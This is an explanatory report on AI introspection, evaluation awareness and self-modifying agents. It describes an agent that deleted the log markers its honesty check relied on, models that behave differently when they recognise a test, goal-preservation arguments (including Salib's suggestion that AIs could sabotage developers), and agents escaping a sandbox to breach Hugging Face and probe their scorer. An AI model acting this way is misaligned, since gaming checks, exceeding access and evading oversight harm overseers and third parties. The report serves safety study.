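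A fuel gauge stuck on "full" is accurate when the tank is full, but it fails the second condition because its reading doesn't depend on the fuel level. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) describes critics' concern that models' reports can likewise be correct without depending on the state they describe. A chatbot that calls itself a language model because its developer trained it to say so has the same problem.

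Another approach is to compare the model with an outside observer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which one model learned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour predicted it less accurately, which suggests that the first had information that the records did not contain. But the survey also reports a negative result. Song and colleagues asked models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models.

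### Putting a word into a model's activity

AwarenessBench scores what models say about themselves. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, changed a model's internal state so that he would know what a correct report was.

As a model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, which change with the text, unlike the weights. Lindsey found the pattern for a word such as "bread" by recording the activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for the same request with other words in its place. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activity, added the pattern for "bread" to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

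A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it noticed an injected thought, and named the right concept. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept. Otherwise it might have inferred the injection from noticing that it was talking about a concept, such as bread, for no reason.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but even at the best layer and injection strength they succeeded only about 20% of the time. In most failures, the model denied detecting anything. After an injection of "ocean", for example, its denial included the sentence "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

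A success rate of 20% would mean little if the models often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models did so. If the true rate of false alarms were 3%, the chance of 100 clean trials would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found that injections did not make it say yes to everything. In another version, he invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming a detection. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

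The ability depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

A further experiment tested whether models use this information without being asked to introspect. Lindsey made a model appear to have answered a question with the irrelevant word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to. It usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the answer, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its report therefore depended on its earlier internal state, which is evidence of introspection. But the report was false, since Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

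### Noticing that something is wrong

Other researchers repeated and criticised these experiments in 2026. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, on 821 concepts. At the best layer, and counting only coherent answers, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama detected 32%. Neither model gave a false alarm, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But even at the best layers, they named the right concept only about 13% or 14% of the time.

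When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is, and then make up the content. They compare this to a well-known account of human introspection, in which people notice something about their own thinking and invent an explanation for it.

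An injection evidently also makes a model more willing to agree to strange claims. In control questions at one of the settings where introspection looked most convincing, Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it could feel itself having hands, and in 16% of coherent trials it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the introspection question at the same setting, so the researchers still think the effect is real.

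Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, pointed out that "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were always true together in Lindsey's trials, so a model could answer correctly by detecting either one. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations unchanged. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's result, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. The models did little better when the researchers added "someone manipulated the prompt" as a possible answer.

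Singh and colleagues accept that the models' reports depend on their internal states, but object that nearly everything a model says does too. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number grew too large would detect many injections, but nobody would call it introspection. Singh and colleagues ask instead for something like reflection in Smith's and Maes's sense.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides some evidence that the detection process is more complicated than a single threshold. It traces detection in Gemma3-27B to two groups of internal features. The first group responds to many kinds of disturbance and, when active, suppresses the second, which would otherwise make the model answer "No". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention,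 in a task where the visible text stayed the same and so could not reveal the intervention.

The same work on Gemma shows that a test can greatly underestimate a model's ability. Training chatbots to refuse certain requests also seems to make them deny having internal states. When the researchers removed the internal pattern responsible for refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly found that injections changed the probabilities that open models gave to possible answers, even though the models' answers denied that anything had happened. A regulator who set a limit on self-awareness and relied on models' answers to test for it could approve a system whose hidden ability exceeded the limit.

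The most negative result comes from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026). Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight smaller models, with up to 15 billion parameters, and asked them whether anything had changed. He scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered trial gets a higher "something changed" score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Over more than 11,000 paired trials, the models scored 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

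In two of the models, however, a simple program could tell from the activations whether Ferrara had altered them, with 95.8% accuracy in one and 75% in the other. A model that he trained to report alterations made no mistakes in 200 trials. The untrained models failed because the information in their activations did not reach their answers. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) similarly found that an internal state associated with pain changed a model's behaviour, but that questions about the state produced almost no more reports of it than the controls did.

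Ferrara's models were much smaller than Lederman and Mahowald's, which may explain part of the disagreement. Together, the experiments are good evidence that some large models can sometimes detect a disturbance in their own activity, but much weaker evidence that they can observe their own thoughts.

### Recognising a test

Models are much better at recognising tests, probably because most of the clues are in the text in front of them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 413 transcripts from safety and ability tests and 333 from real use to 12 models, and asked questions such as whether each interaction was meant to get a task done or to measure the model. The AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model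 from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, but a model in the middle of a task might never consider the question. The scores also rest on the assumptions that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested, and that public chats and coding sessions resemble real use as a whole.

Developers read the reasoning that many models write out before answering to see how often they think about tests unprompted. Such remarks were already becoming more common in 2025. In one experimental OpenAI training run, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues report that it rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two companies used different tests, so the rise in each case matters more than the difference between their rates.

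System cards, the reports developers publish about new models, show that the problem continued in 2026. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It also says that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of test awareness, which the model did not always put into words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider the results alongside the findings on test awareness.

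Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that this model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it did not say so. Researchers can look for silent recognition by examining the model's activations. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, this kind of analysis suggested that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. That figure is second-hand, but it suggests that reading only the model's reasoning will miss some cases.

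### Why the test result suffers

Freezing the weights does not stop a model from behaving differently in tests that it recognises, and the damage to the results depends on how many it recognises. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply at rate q when it does not think it is under test, and that it recognises a share d of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then see dangerous replies at the rate

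**q × (1 − d)**

In the earlier example, a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 had only about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the testers see a rate of 1 in 10,000, and the model has about a 74% chance of passing all 3,000. The testers would need roughly 30,000 tests to be as confident as before. They would also need to know that d was 90%, which they may not be able to learn from the model's own reasoning.

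A model that recognizes it is in a simulation can also look more dangerous than it is, because it may behave worse than usual if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

All of this requires the model to act on what it recognises, and many models seem to do so only slightly, if at all. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between contexts. It also cites a finding that models which say they are being tested do not behave very differently as a result. Anthropic reports that test awareness had only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8, but considers the trend worth watching.

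On the other hand, several research groups have strengthened or weakened the internal patterns connected with test awareness, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues report that this changed models' safety-relevant behavior. The effect is therefore real in at least some models, but developers have to measure its size in each model, because a small effect in this year's model may not stay small in next year's.

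A model may also behave during training in ways that preserve its current values, which would give it some influence over its future weights without write access to them. Freezing the weights does not limit what a model does with its tools, as the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face showed.

### Confidence that saves work

The same self-knowledge has practical benefits, and calibrated confidence is the easiest to measure. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Its stated confidence is 95% for 700 answers and 45% for the other 300, and both figures are accurate. A person who checks only the 300 low-confidence answers will leave about 35 wrong answers uncorrected. Without the confidence figures, someone who checked 300 answers at random would leave about 140.

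A model's confidence can even carry information that its answers leave out. One of Ferrara's models gave the same answer every time he asked whether its activity had changed, but it was noticeably less confident when he had changed it. Its confidence distinguished the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647, which is too weak to rely on but better than its answers, which didn't distinguish them at all.

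Models can also report faults in their work. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any of its previous models to leave flawed code unreported. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the improvement may come as much from honesty as from self-knowledge.

### Self-reports that auditors can check

A model that can describe its habits might also warn people about harmful ones. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested this on three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). They fine-tuned some copies on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Both kinds of training can make a model harmful in unrelated ways, such as encouraging violence. The researchers then tried to reverse this by training the same copies on correct answers or secure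 code.

At each stage, the researchers measured how harmful the models' replies were and asked the models to rate themselves, for example as good or evil, without showing them their previous replies. In one version of the self-rating, a model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, depending on which description fitted it. All scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Training material | Harmfulness after bad training | Self-rating | Harmfulness after corrective training | Self-rating |
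|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Computer code | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models behaved well and rated themselves as harmless. After the bad training, they became more harmful and rated themselves as more harmful. Across 15 versions of the models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a correlation of 0.79, so an auditor who asked the models about themselves would have learned something useful.

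Corrective training, however, made the trivia models describe themselves as nearly harmless, even though their replies were still much more harmful than at the start. The comparison is rough because the researchers scored only the worst of ten replies to each request. Still, an auditor who relied on the self-ratings would have greatly overestimated how well the corrective training had worked.

People therefore have to check a self-report against other evidence, such as the model's behaviour (as Vaugrante and colleagues did) or its activations (as Ferrara recommends). A model's written reasoning is not enough on its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the right answer. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned this in only a minority of cases.

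An auditor's findings about how far to trust a model's self-reports, like other test results, may no longer hold once the weights change. In the trivia experiment, the models' self-ratings tracked harmfulness fairly well after the first round of training but poorly after the second. If the models had been able to retrain themselves between audits, the auditor would have had no reason to expect this change.

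## Coding agents that rewrite their own programs

A coding agent with frozen weights can still change how it works, because its scaffold is a program it can edit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let such an agent repeatedly rewrite its own scaffold, tested each new version, and kept those that could still edit code.

The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a realistic AI system, for much the same reason that the cake-baking robot's safety module could not approve a new sorting method. Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing and kept a varied population, an idea they borrowed from Darwin.

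### One round of the loop

The process starts with one simple agent, built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has a tool that runs commands and a tool that displays or overwrites whole files. Each round then has five steps:

1. A fixed program chooses a parent from the archive, which holds the first agent and every later version that can still edit code.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's source code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
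3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent, its child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children go on to a total of 200.
5. The child joins the archive with its score. If it has lost the ability to edit code, the program discards it.

The fifth step matters because self-editing often goes wrong. Only 51.3% of the children in the main experiment could still edit code.

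The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, its weight in the draw is

**1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)**

Suppose the archive holds three agents. The first solves 50% of its tasks and has four children, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The second solves 40% and has no children, so its weight is 0.27. The third solves 20% and also has no children, so its weight is 0.05. Dividing each weight by the total gives chances of about 24%, 65% and 11%. The program is most likely to pick the second agent, which performs well and hasn't been explored yet, but even the weakest agent has some chance.

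Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, but each later had descendants that beat every earlier version.

### What the self-editing added

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The first agent had solved 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

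These gains came from fairly mundane edits. The agents learned to view a few lines of a file at a time and to replace one passage without rewriting the rest. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues ran three weakened versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of tasks, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

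| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third row, the agents improve but the editor stays fixed, so the improvement is not recursive. That version still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench. Recursive self-improvement therefore accounts for perhaps a third of the gain, though the comparison is not very precise because Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot. The full system also cost about twice as much to run as the versions in the last two rows. Still, the gains with a fixed editor tapered off early, as one would expect if better editors make better edits.

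Some of the improvement carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in the first scaffold and 59.5% in the best one. Nobody had retrained the model, so a system can evidently become more capable even when the weights of its underlying model stay fixed. A safety test of a model in one scaffold might therefore say little about the same model in another. The scaffold that evolved on Polyglot helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet much less, raising its score on that benchmark from 35.6% to 36.8%.

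The agents could not edit the model's weights or the program that chose parents and kept the archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting agents modify both in future work.

### An agent that defeated the check

Another experiment used the same loop to fix a fault. When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its results without running the tool. In one case it reported that all the tests had passed when it had not run any.

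To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program add special markers to its records whenever a tool actually ran. If the model produced the markers in its own text, it was imitating a tool instead of using one. Agents that used real tools without imitating any could score up to 2 points.

One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another scored the full 2 after only two edits in its lineage, but its model still made up tool results. Against instructions, the agent had removed from its records the markers that the check looked for. The edit looked like a routine change to log formatting.

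The check failed because it relied on records from code that the agent could edit. A program outside the agent's write access could have kept the records instead. The robot arm that calculates its distance from people with a self-model it can revise has the same weakness. Nothing here shows that the agent set out to cheat, since the loop rewards any version that scores well and would have rewarded an accidental removal just as much.

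The experiment also gives some evidence that self-knowledge makes self-modification more dangerous. The researchers normally hid the checking code while the agents edited themselves. When the code was left visible, so that the agents could see how the score worked, they defeated the check more often. Hiding the code did not fully prevent this.

As safeguards, Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with strict time limits and limited network access. They monitored the changes, kept a record of every edit and did not use the agents for real work. In the main experiments they found no sign of harmful behaviour. The sandbox would have limited the damage from a dangerous edit, and the record let people trace which edit had removed the markers. But no person approved edits before they took effect, so a bad agent with a misleading score could still enter the archive.

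### Rewriting the rewriter

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an earlier system, *Gödel Agent*, that went further in one respect. It reads its own program in the computer's memory and can replace parts of it while running, including the code that decides on edits and carries them out. They call the reading part "self-awareness" and explain that they mean only the agent's access to its own code and files, with no claim about consciousness.

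The language model GPT-4o did the self-editing, and the researchers tested the resulting problem-solving methods with the weaker GPT-3.5. On a set of multilingual mathematics problems, the score rose from 28.0% with the starting method to 64.2%. A version without restrictions reached 90.6%, mainly because it began calling more powerful models. A rule that froze the agent's weights would not have prevented this, because an agent can call a better model without changing its own weights.

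The greater freedom made the agent less reliable. In 100 trials, its performance dropped temporarily in 92 and ended up below the starting level in 14. In 4 trials the program stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it used to improve itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine largely avoids this last problem because a fixed program discards a broken child agent and keeps its parent.

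Yin and colleagues also warn that an agent may become too complex to understand itself. An agent that could at first read and edit all its code might lose that ability as the code grew. If so, self-modification would slow down for lack of self-knowledge, though nobody has worked out when that would happen.

### Editing without a test score

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, investigated whether an agent could improve itself without the expense of testing every child on dozens of tasks. Their system, ELITE, examines its own source code for limitations and proposes several improvements. It builds each one separately from the same parent, then compares the resulting programs to see which changes complement each other, overlap or conflict. Finally, it writes a new version that combines the compatible changes.

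The new version only has to pass automatic checks that it runs, stays within the permitted scope and can still use its tools. Coding tasks do not influence the choice. The checks are essential, because performance collapsed when the researchers removed the filter for invalid programs.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE improved its first agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% in the same comparison, and a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 88.3%. The three final scores differ by less than two tasks. ELITE took about a ninth as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine and about a third as long as the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

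This helps safety in one way, because an agent would gain nothing from using the trick with the markers to inflate a score that plays no part in selection. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests also leave a record of every version that people can consult. ELITE produces new versions faster and leaves less evidence of how each one behaves, unless someone tests them separately.

Other recent systems can change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. Ren and colleagues describe one that puts the task-solving and self-improving code in a single editable program, and another that changes its evaluation criteria during the search. The second is more worrying, because a system that can change its own evaluation criteria can meet them without getting better.

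### Self-knowledge first, weights last

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, July 2026) proposes an agent designed to combine self-awareness and self-modification. The agent keeps a detailed model of its own identity, goals, abilities, uncertainty, permissions and history, and uses it to decide which changes to propose. By "personal singularity", Yang means an assistant that also helps its user become more capable. Yang presents only a design, not a working system.

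Before each change, the agent uses its self-model to predict the effect on quality, cost, risk and the range of tasks it can handle. An external evaluator then measures the real effect. If the agent predicts a gain of 8 points and gets 1, its prediction was off by 7. Repeated errors of this size lower confidence in its later proposals and may restrict what it can try.

The agent can't write the most important parts of its self-model. Its identity and permissions come from signed records, and its ability estimates come from tests. It also can't edit its permissions, the evaluator, the audit log or the shutdown mechanism. Yang treats the agent as an untrusted source of proposals, which is sensible given what happened to the markers.

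The paper also ranks changes by risk. The examples in the last column apply this ranking to the systems above.

| What changes | Yang's risk level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The current answer or plan | Low | A corrected draft |
| Memory | Low to moderate | A saved note |
| Skills and tools | Moderate | The Darwin Gödel Machine's better file editor |
| Prompts, planning and similar policies | Moderate to high | Its practice of making several attempts |
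| Weights | High | None of these agents |
| The improvement process itself | High to very high | Gödel Agent's edits to its own editing code |

The order of development follows roughly the same ranking. The first version is not allowed to make lasting changes to itself. Developers then build the self-model and check that it accurately represents the agent's identity, its current task, the basis of its claims and the limits of its competence. The agent may use the self-model to improve itself only after passing these checks. Changes to the weights and to the improvement process are both left to the last stage, once the earlier controls have proved reliable.

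By this ranking, Gödel Agent already makes the riskiest kind of change, even though its weights stay frozen. That rating seems too severe for a small experiment with a 2024 model, but Yang is right that weights are not the only thing to watch.

### How much self-knowledge an edit takes

The Darwin Gödel Machine needs little self-knowledge. A separate model diagnoses the fault, and the parent agent receives an ordinary request to add a feature to a folder of code. The parent could do this well without recognising the code as its own. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent make its own diagnosis, but their results did not depend on this.

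Gödel Agent needs to find and understand its own running code, because a mistake in that code can stop it immediately. ELITE needs a better understanding, because it has no test scores and must judge from the code alone what limits its performance and which changes will work together. Yang's agent would need the most understanding, because it would have to predict the effects of its edits and know how reliable those predictions are.

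None of the three working systems needs information about who supervises it, whether its task is a test, or what will happen to it afterwards. The self-knowledge that helps an agent edit itself is mostly knowledge of software. Banning write access to the scaffold would therefore stop this kind of self-modification directly, while a ban on self-aware AI that targeted lasting goals or awareness of being tested would barely affect it.

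### Whether an AI would choose to change itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers' program initiates every edit. Gödel Agent decides whether to make another edit, but its instructions encourage it to keep improving. Neither system shows what an AI with goals of its own would do if it had write access to its own code and nobody had asked it to change anything.

In his influential paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that almost any AI with goals would try to become more capable while protecting those goals. An AI whose goal is to win at chess has a reason to install a faster search method. It also has a reason to refuse an edit that would give it the goal of losing, because it would then lose games that it currently aims to win.

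Tom Everitt and colleagues examined this argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They found that it holds for some agents and fails for others, depending on which goals an agent uses to judge the future. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be what happens on each future day. The agent's present goal gives each day a score u₀, and the goal it will have on day t gives a score uₜ. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later days count. In simplified form, an agent that judges the future by its present goal adds up

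**u₀(x₁) + γu₀(x₂) + γ²u₀(x₃) + …**

while an agent that judges each day by the goal it will have on that day adds up

**u₁(x₁) + γu₂(x₂) + γ²u₃(x₃) + …**

Suppose a cleaning robot gets a point for each room it cleans and manages 6 rooms a day. It could edit its goal so that every day scores 10 points whatever it does, and after that it would stop cleaning. Over three days, with γ set to 1 for simplicity, the totals are:

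| Choice | Judged by the present goal | Judged by future goals |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal and clean | 18 | 18 |
| Edit the goal and stop cleaning | 0 | 30 |

The robot that uses its present goal leaves the goal alone. The robot that uses future goals edits it and never cleans again.

A third kind of agent judges the future by its present goal but fails to foresee that an edit will change its behaviour. A robot of this kind assumes that it will clean 6 rooms a day either way, so both choices appear to be worth 18 points. It has no reason to seek or avoid the edit, and might make it by accident. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent judges the future by its present goals and anticipates the effects of its edits.

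The second requirement is a form of self-awareness. To protect its goals, an agent has to know something about how its code produces its behaviour, so banning that knowledge might make accidental changes more likely. Yang's demand that an agent predict the effects of its edits addresses the same problem.

The missing markers resemble the case in which future goals determine how the future is judged. The loop scored each new agent partly from records that the agent's edited code produced, so an edit could change the measurement as well as the behaviour. Measuring every agent with tools that no edit could change would have been like judging the future by a fixed standard.

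In this result, "harmless" means only that the agent will keep its goal, which may be a bad one. An agent that protects its goals from its own edits also has a reason to protect them from its developers, who may want to correct them. The mathematics describes ideal agents that reason without error, and current language models may not have a single stable goal to protect.

### Fear of an improved version

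In a May 2024 paper, Salib accepts that an AI would protect its goals but disputes that it would want to improve itself. The usual argument for fearing advanced AI is that people cannot be sure a more capable system will share their goals. Salib argues that an AI faces the same uncertainty about any more capable system it builds or becomes.

He considers an AI that makes paper clips and plans a better version of itself. If it builds a separate system with the same goal, that goal may refer to the new system's own clips, so the two would compete for the same steel. The AI could avoid this by updating its own weights under the original scoring rule, which would leave only one system. But training does not always produce the goal that the rule describes. The first AI may have come to value bending metal because bending was rewarded, while the improved version discovers casting and comes to value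 that instead. The new version would score higher because it makes more clips, but it would be a disaster for the first AI's goal of bending metal.

Salib supports this with an experiment. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a game where keys were scarce. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. It had learned to value the keys themselves, though they had only been a means to the reward.

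An AI could easily copy its scoring rule into a new version, but its learned goals are much harder to copy because they are spread over billions of weights that nobody, including the AI, can currently interpret. Salib therefore thinks an AI would have about as much trouble aligning its successor with its own goals as people have aligning AI with theirs.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and making an improved version share its goals. If it can improve itself before it recognises the risk, it will start and then stop. If it learns to preserve its goals before it can improve itself, it will have no need to stop. Salib thinks the most likely order is recognising the risk, then improving itself, then preserving its goals. He points out that most people can understand why a misaligned AI would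 be dangerous, but only a few can build a more capable AI, and nobody knows how to align one reliably. He therefore expects progress to level off around human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

The argument applies only to an AI that knows its own interests. The AI has to understand that it has goals, and that an improved version might have different goals and would be better at achieving them. Without this knowledge, it would have no reason to fear improving itself. Self-awareness could therefore restrain self-modification, and a ban on self-aware AI could remove that restraint.

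### Why an AI might improve itself anyway

Fear of an outcome is not always a reason to avoid the risk. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 100 units of its goal as it is. An improved version would achieve 300 if it kept the goal and none if it did not. Improvement is worth the gamble if the chance of keeping the goal is above 100/300, or one in three. In general, the chance has to exceed

**value without improvement / value with improvement and the same goal**

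The AI should accept more risk when the possible gain is larger. Salib notes that people will probably stop running old models once they have better ones, and counts this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human progress. But the prospect of replacement also makes staying the same less valuable to an AI. If the AI in the example expects replacement to cut its achievement from 100 units to 30, it should try to improve itself whenever the chance of success is above one in ten.

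The fear also depends on the kind of change. Salib says the difficulty is clearest when an AI trains a new model or retrains itself. Edits to a scaffold don't change the model's weights, so an AI that feared retraining might still be willing to give itself a better file editor. Salib himself discusses two other ways around the problem. An AI could run exact copies of itself, though copies with self-centred goals would compete, and large groups can behave in ways that no member wants. It could also obtain faster hardware, which he considers a relatively limited and low-risk improvement, partly because people would probably notice an AI building a chip factory.

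Competition might also override the fear, because an AI that expects rivals to improve may feel it has to keep up, as companies do now. Salib replies that AIs could cooperate more easily than people, for example by showing one another their code, and that there may be only a few of them at first. He admits in a note that the first reply fits poorly with the rest of his argument, because AIs may be unable to understand one another's code.

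Even if the restraint works, it protects the AI's goals, not ours. Salib suggests that AIs might prevent people from building more capable systems by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or producing false results. He presents this as a way people might be saved from superintelligence, but supporters of a ban on self-awareness fear an AI that secretly sabotages its developers. The restraint would also end as soon as the AI learned how to pass on its goals, even if people had not yet solved the same problem.

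Salib describes the exception most relevant to today's agents in a note. People might use narrow systems with no awareness of their situation to improve AI, which he calls "a serious danger". Such systems fall outside his argument because they have no model of their own goals and so no reason to fear self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine is close to this description. Its agents make the edits the loop assigns, and nothing in the experiments suggests that any of them considered the next version's goals. Systems of this kind will not restrain themselves, so the restraint has to come from limits on write access.

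## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrote their own programs inside a sandbox. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither of the two main reports on the attack describes an agent changing its own weights, so the incident is a useful test of the claim that systems unable to modify themselves pose far less risk.

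Both reports appeared on August 26. One is OpenAI's own technical account. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although some of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and they warn that its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents.

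### From a test to an attack

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service.

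In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another on that service. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to it. A security alert the next day led staff to the test, but the on-call team advised them that they did not need to stop it. On July 4, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the route the agents had used, and resumed testing on July 7. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

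On July 8, agents found another way to leave messages. By July 13, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. On July 11, agents used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to break in. About 700 agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release.

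The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also obtained some private data, four private code repositories and credentials for its internal systems. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. The company reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

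OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, linked it to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and disclosed it publicly on July 21. By then, agents had also gained high-level access to parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company stopped the test, locked down the research model's weights and, on July 25, halted all training and use of that model. It says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

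### Exploring how they were scored

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They soon found another way to produce the flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their method. Much of what they did next was an attempt to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, so at least 86 wanted both. About 60 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI instead emphasizes that agents were looking for solutions online.

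Both accounts say the agents were exploring, and the investigators say they were mostly exploring their own situation. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". This is some support for restricting self-exploration, since an agent with no interest in how people scored it would have had less reason to attack.

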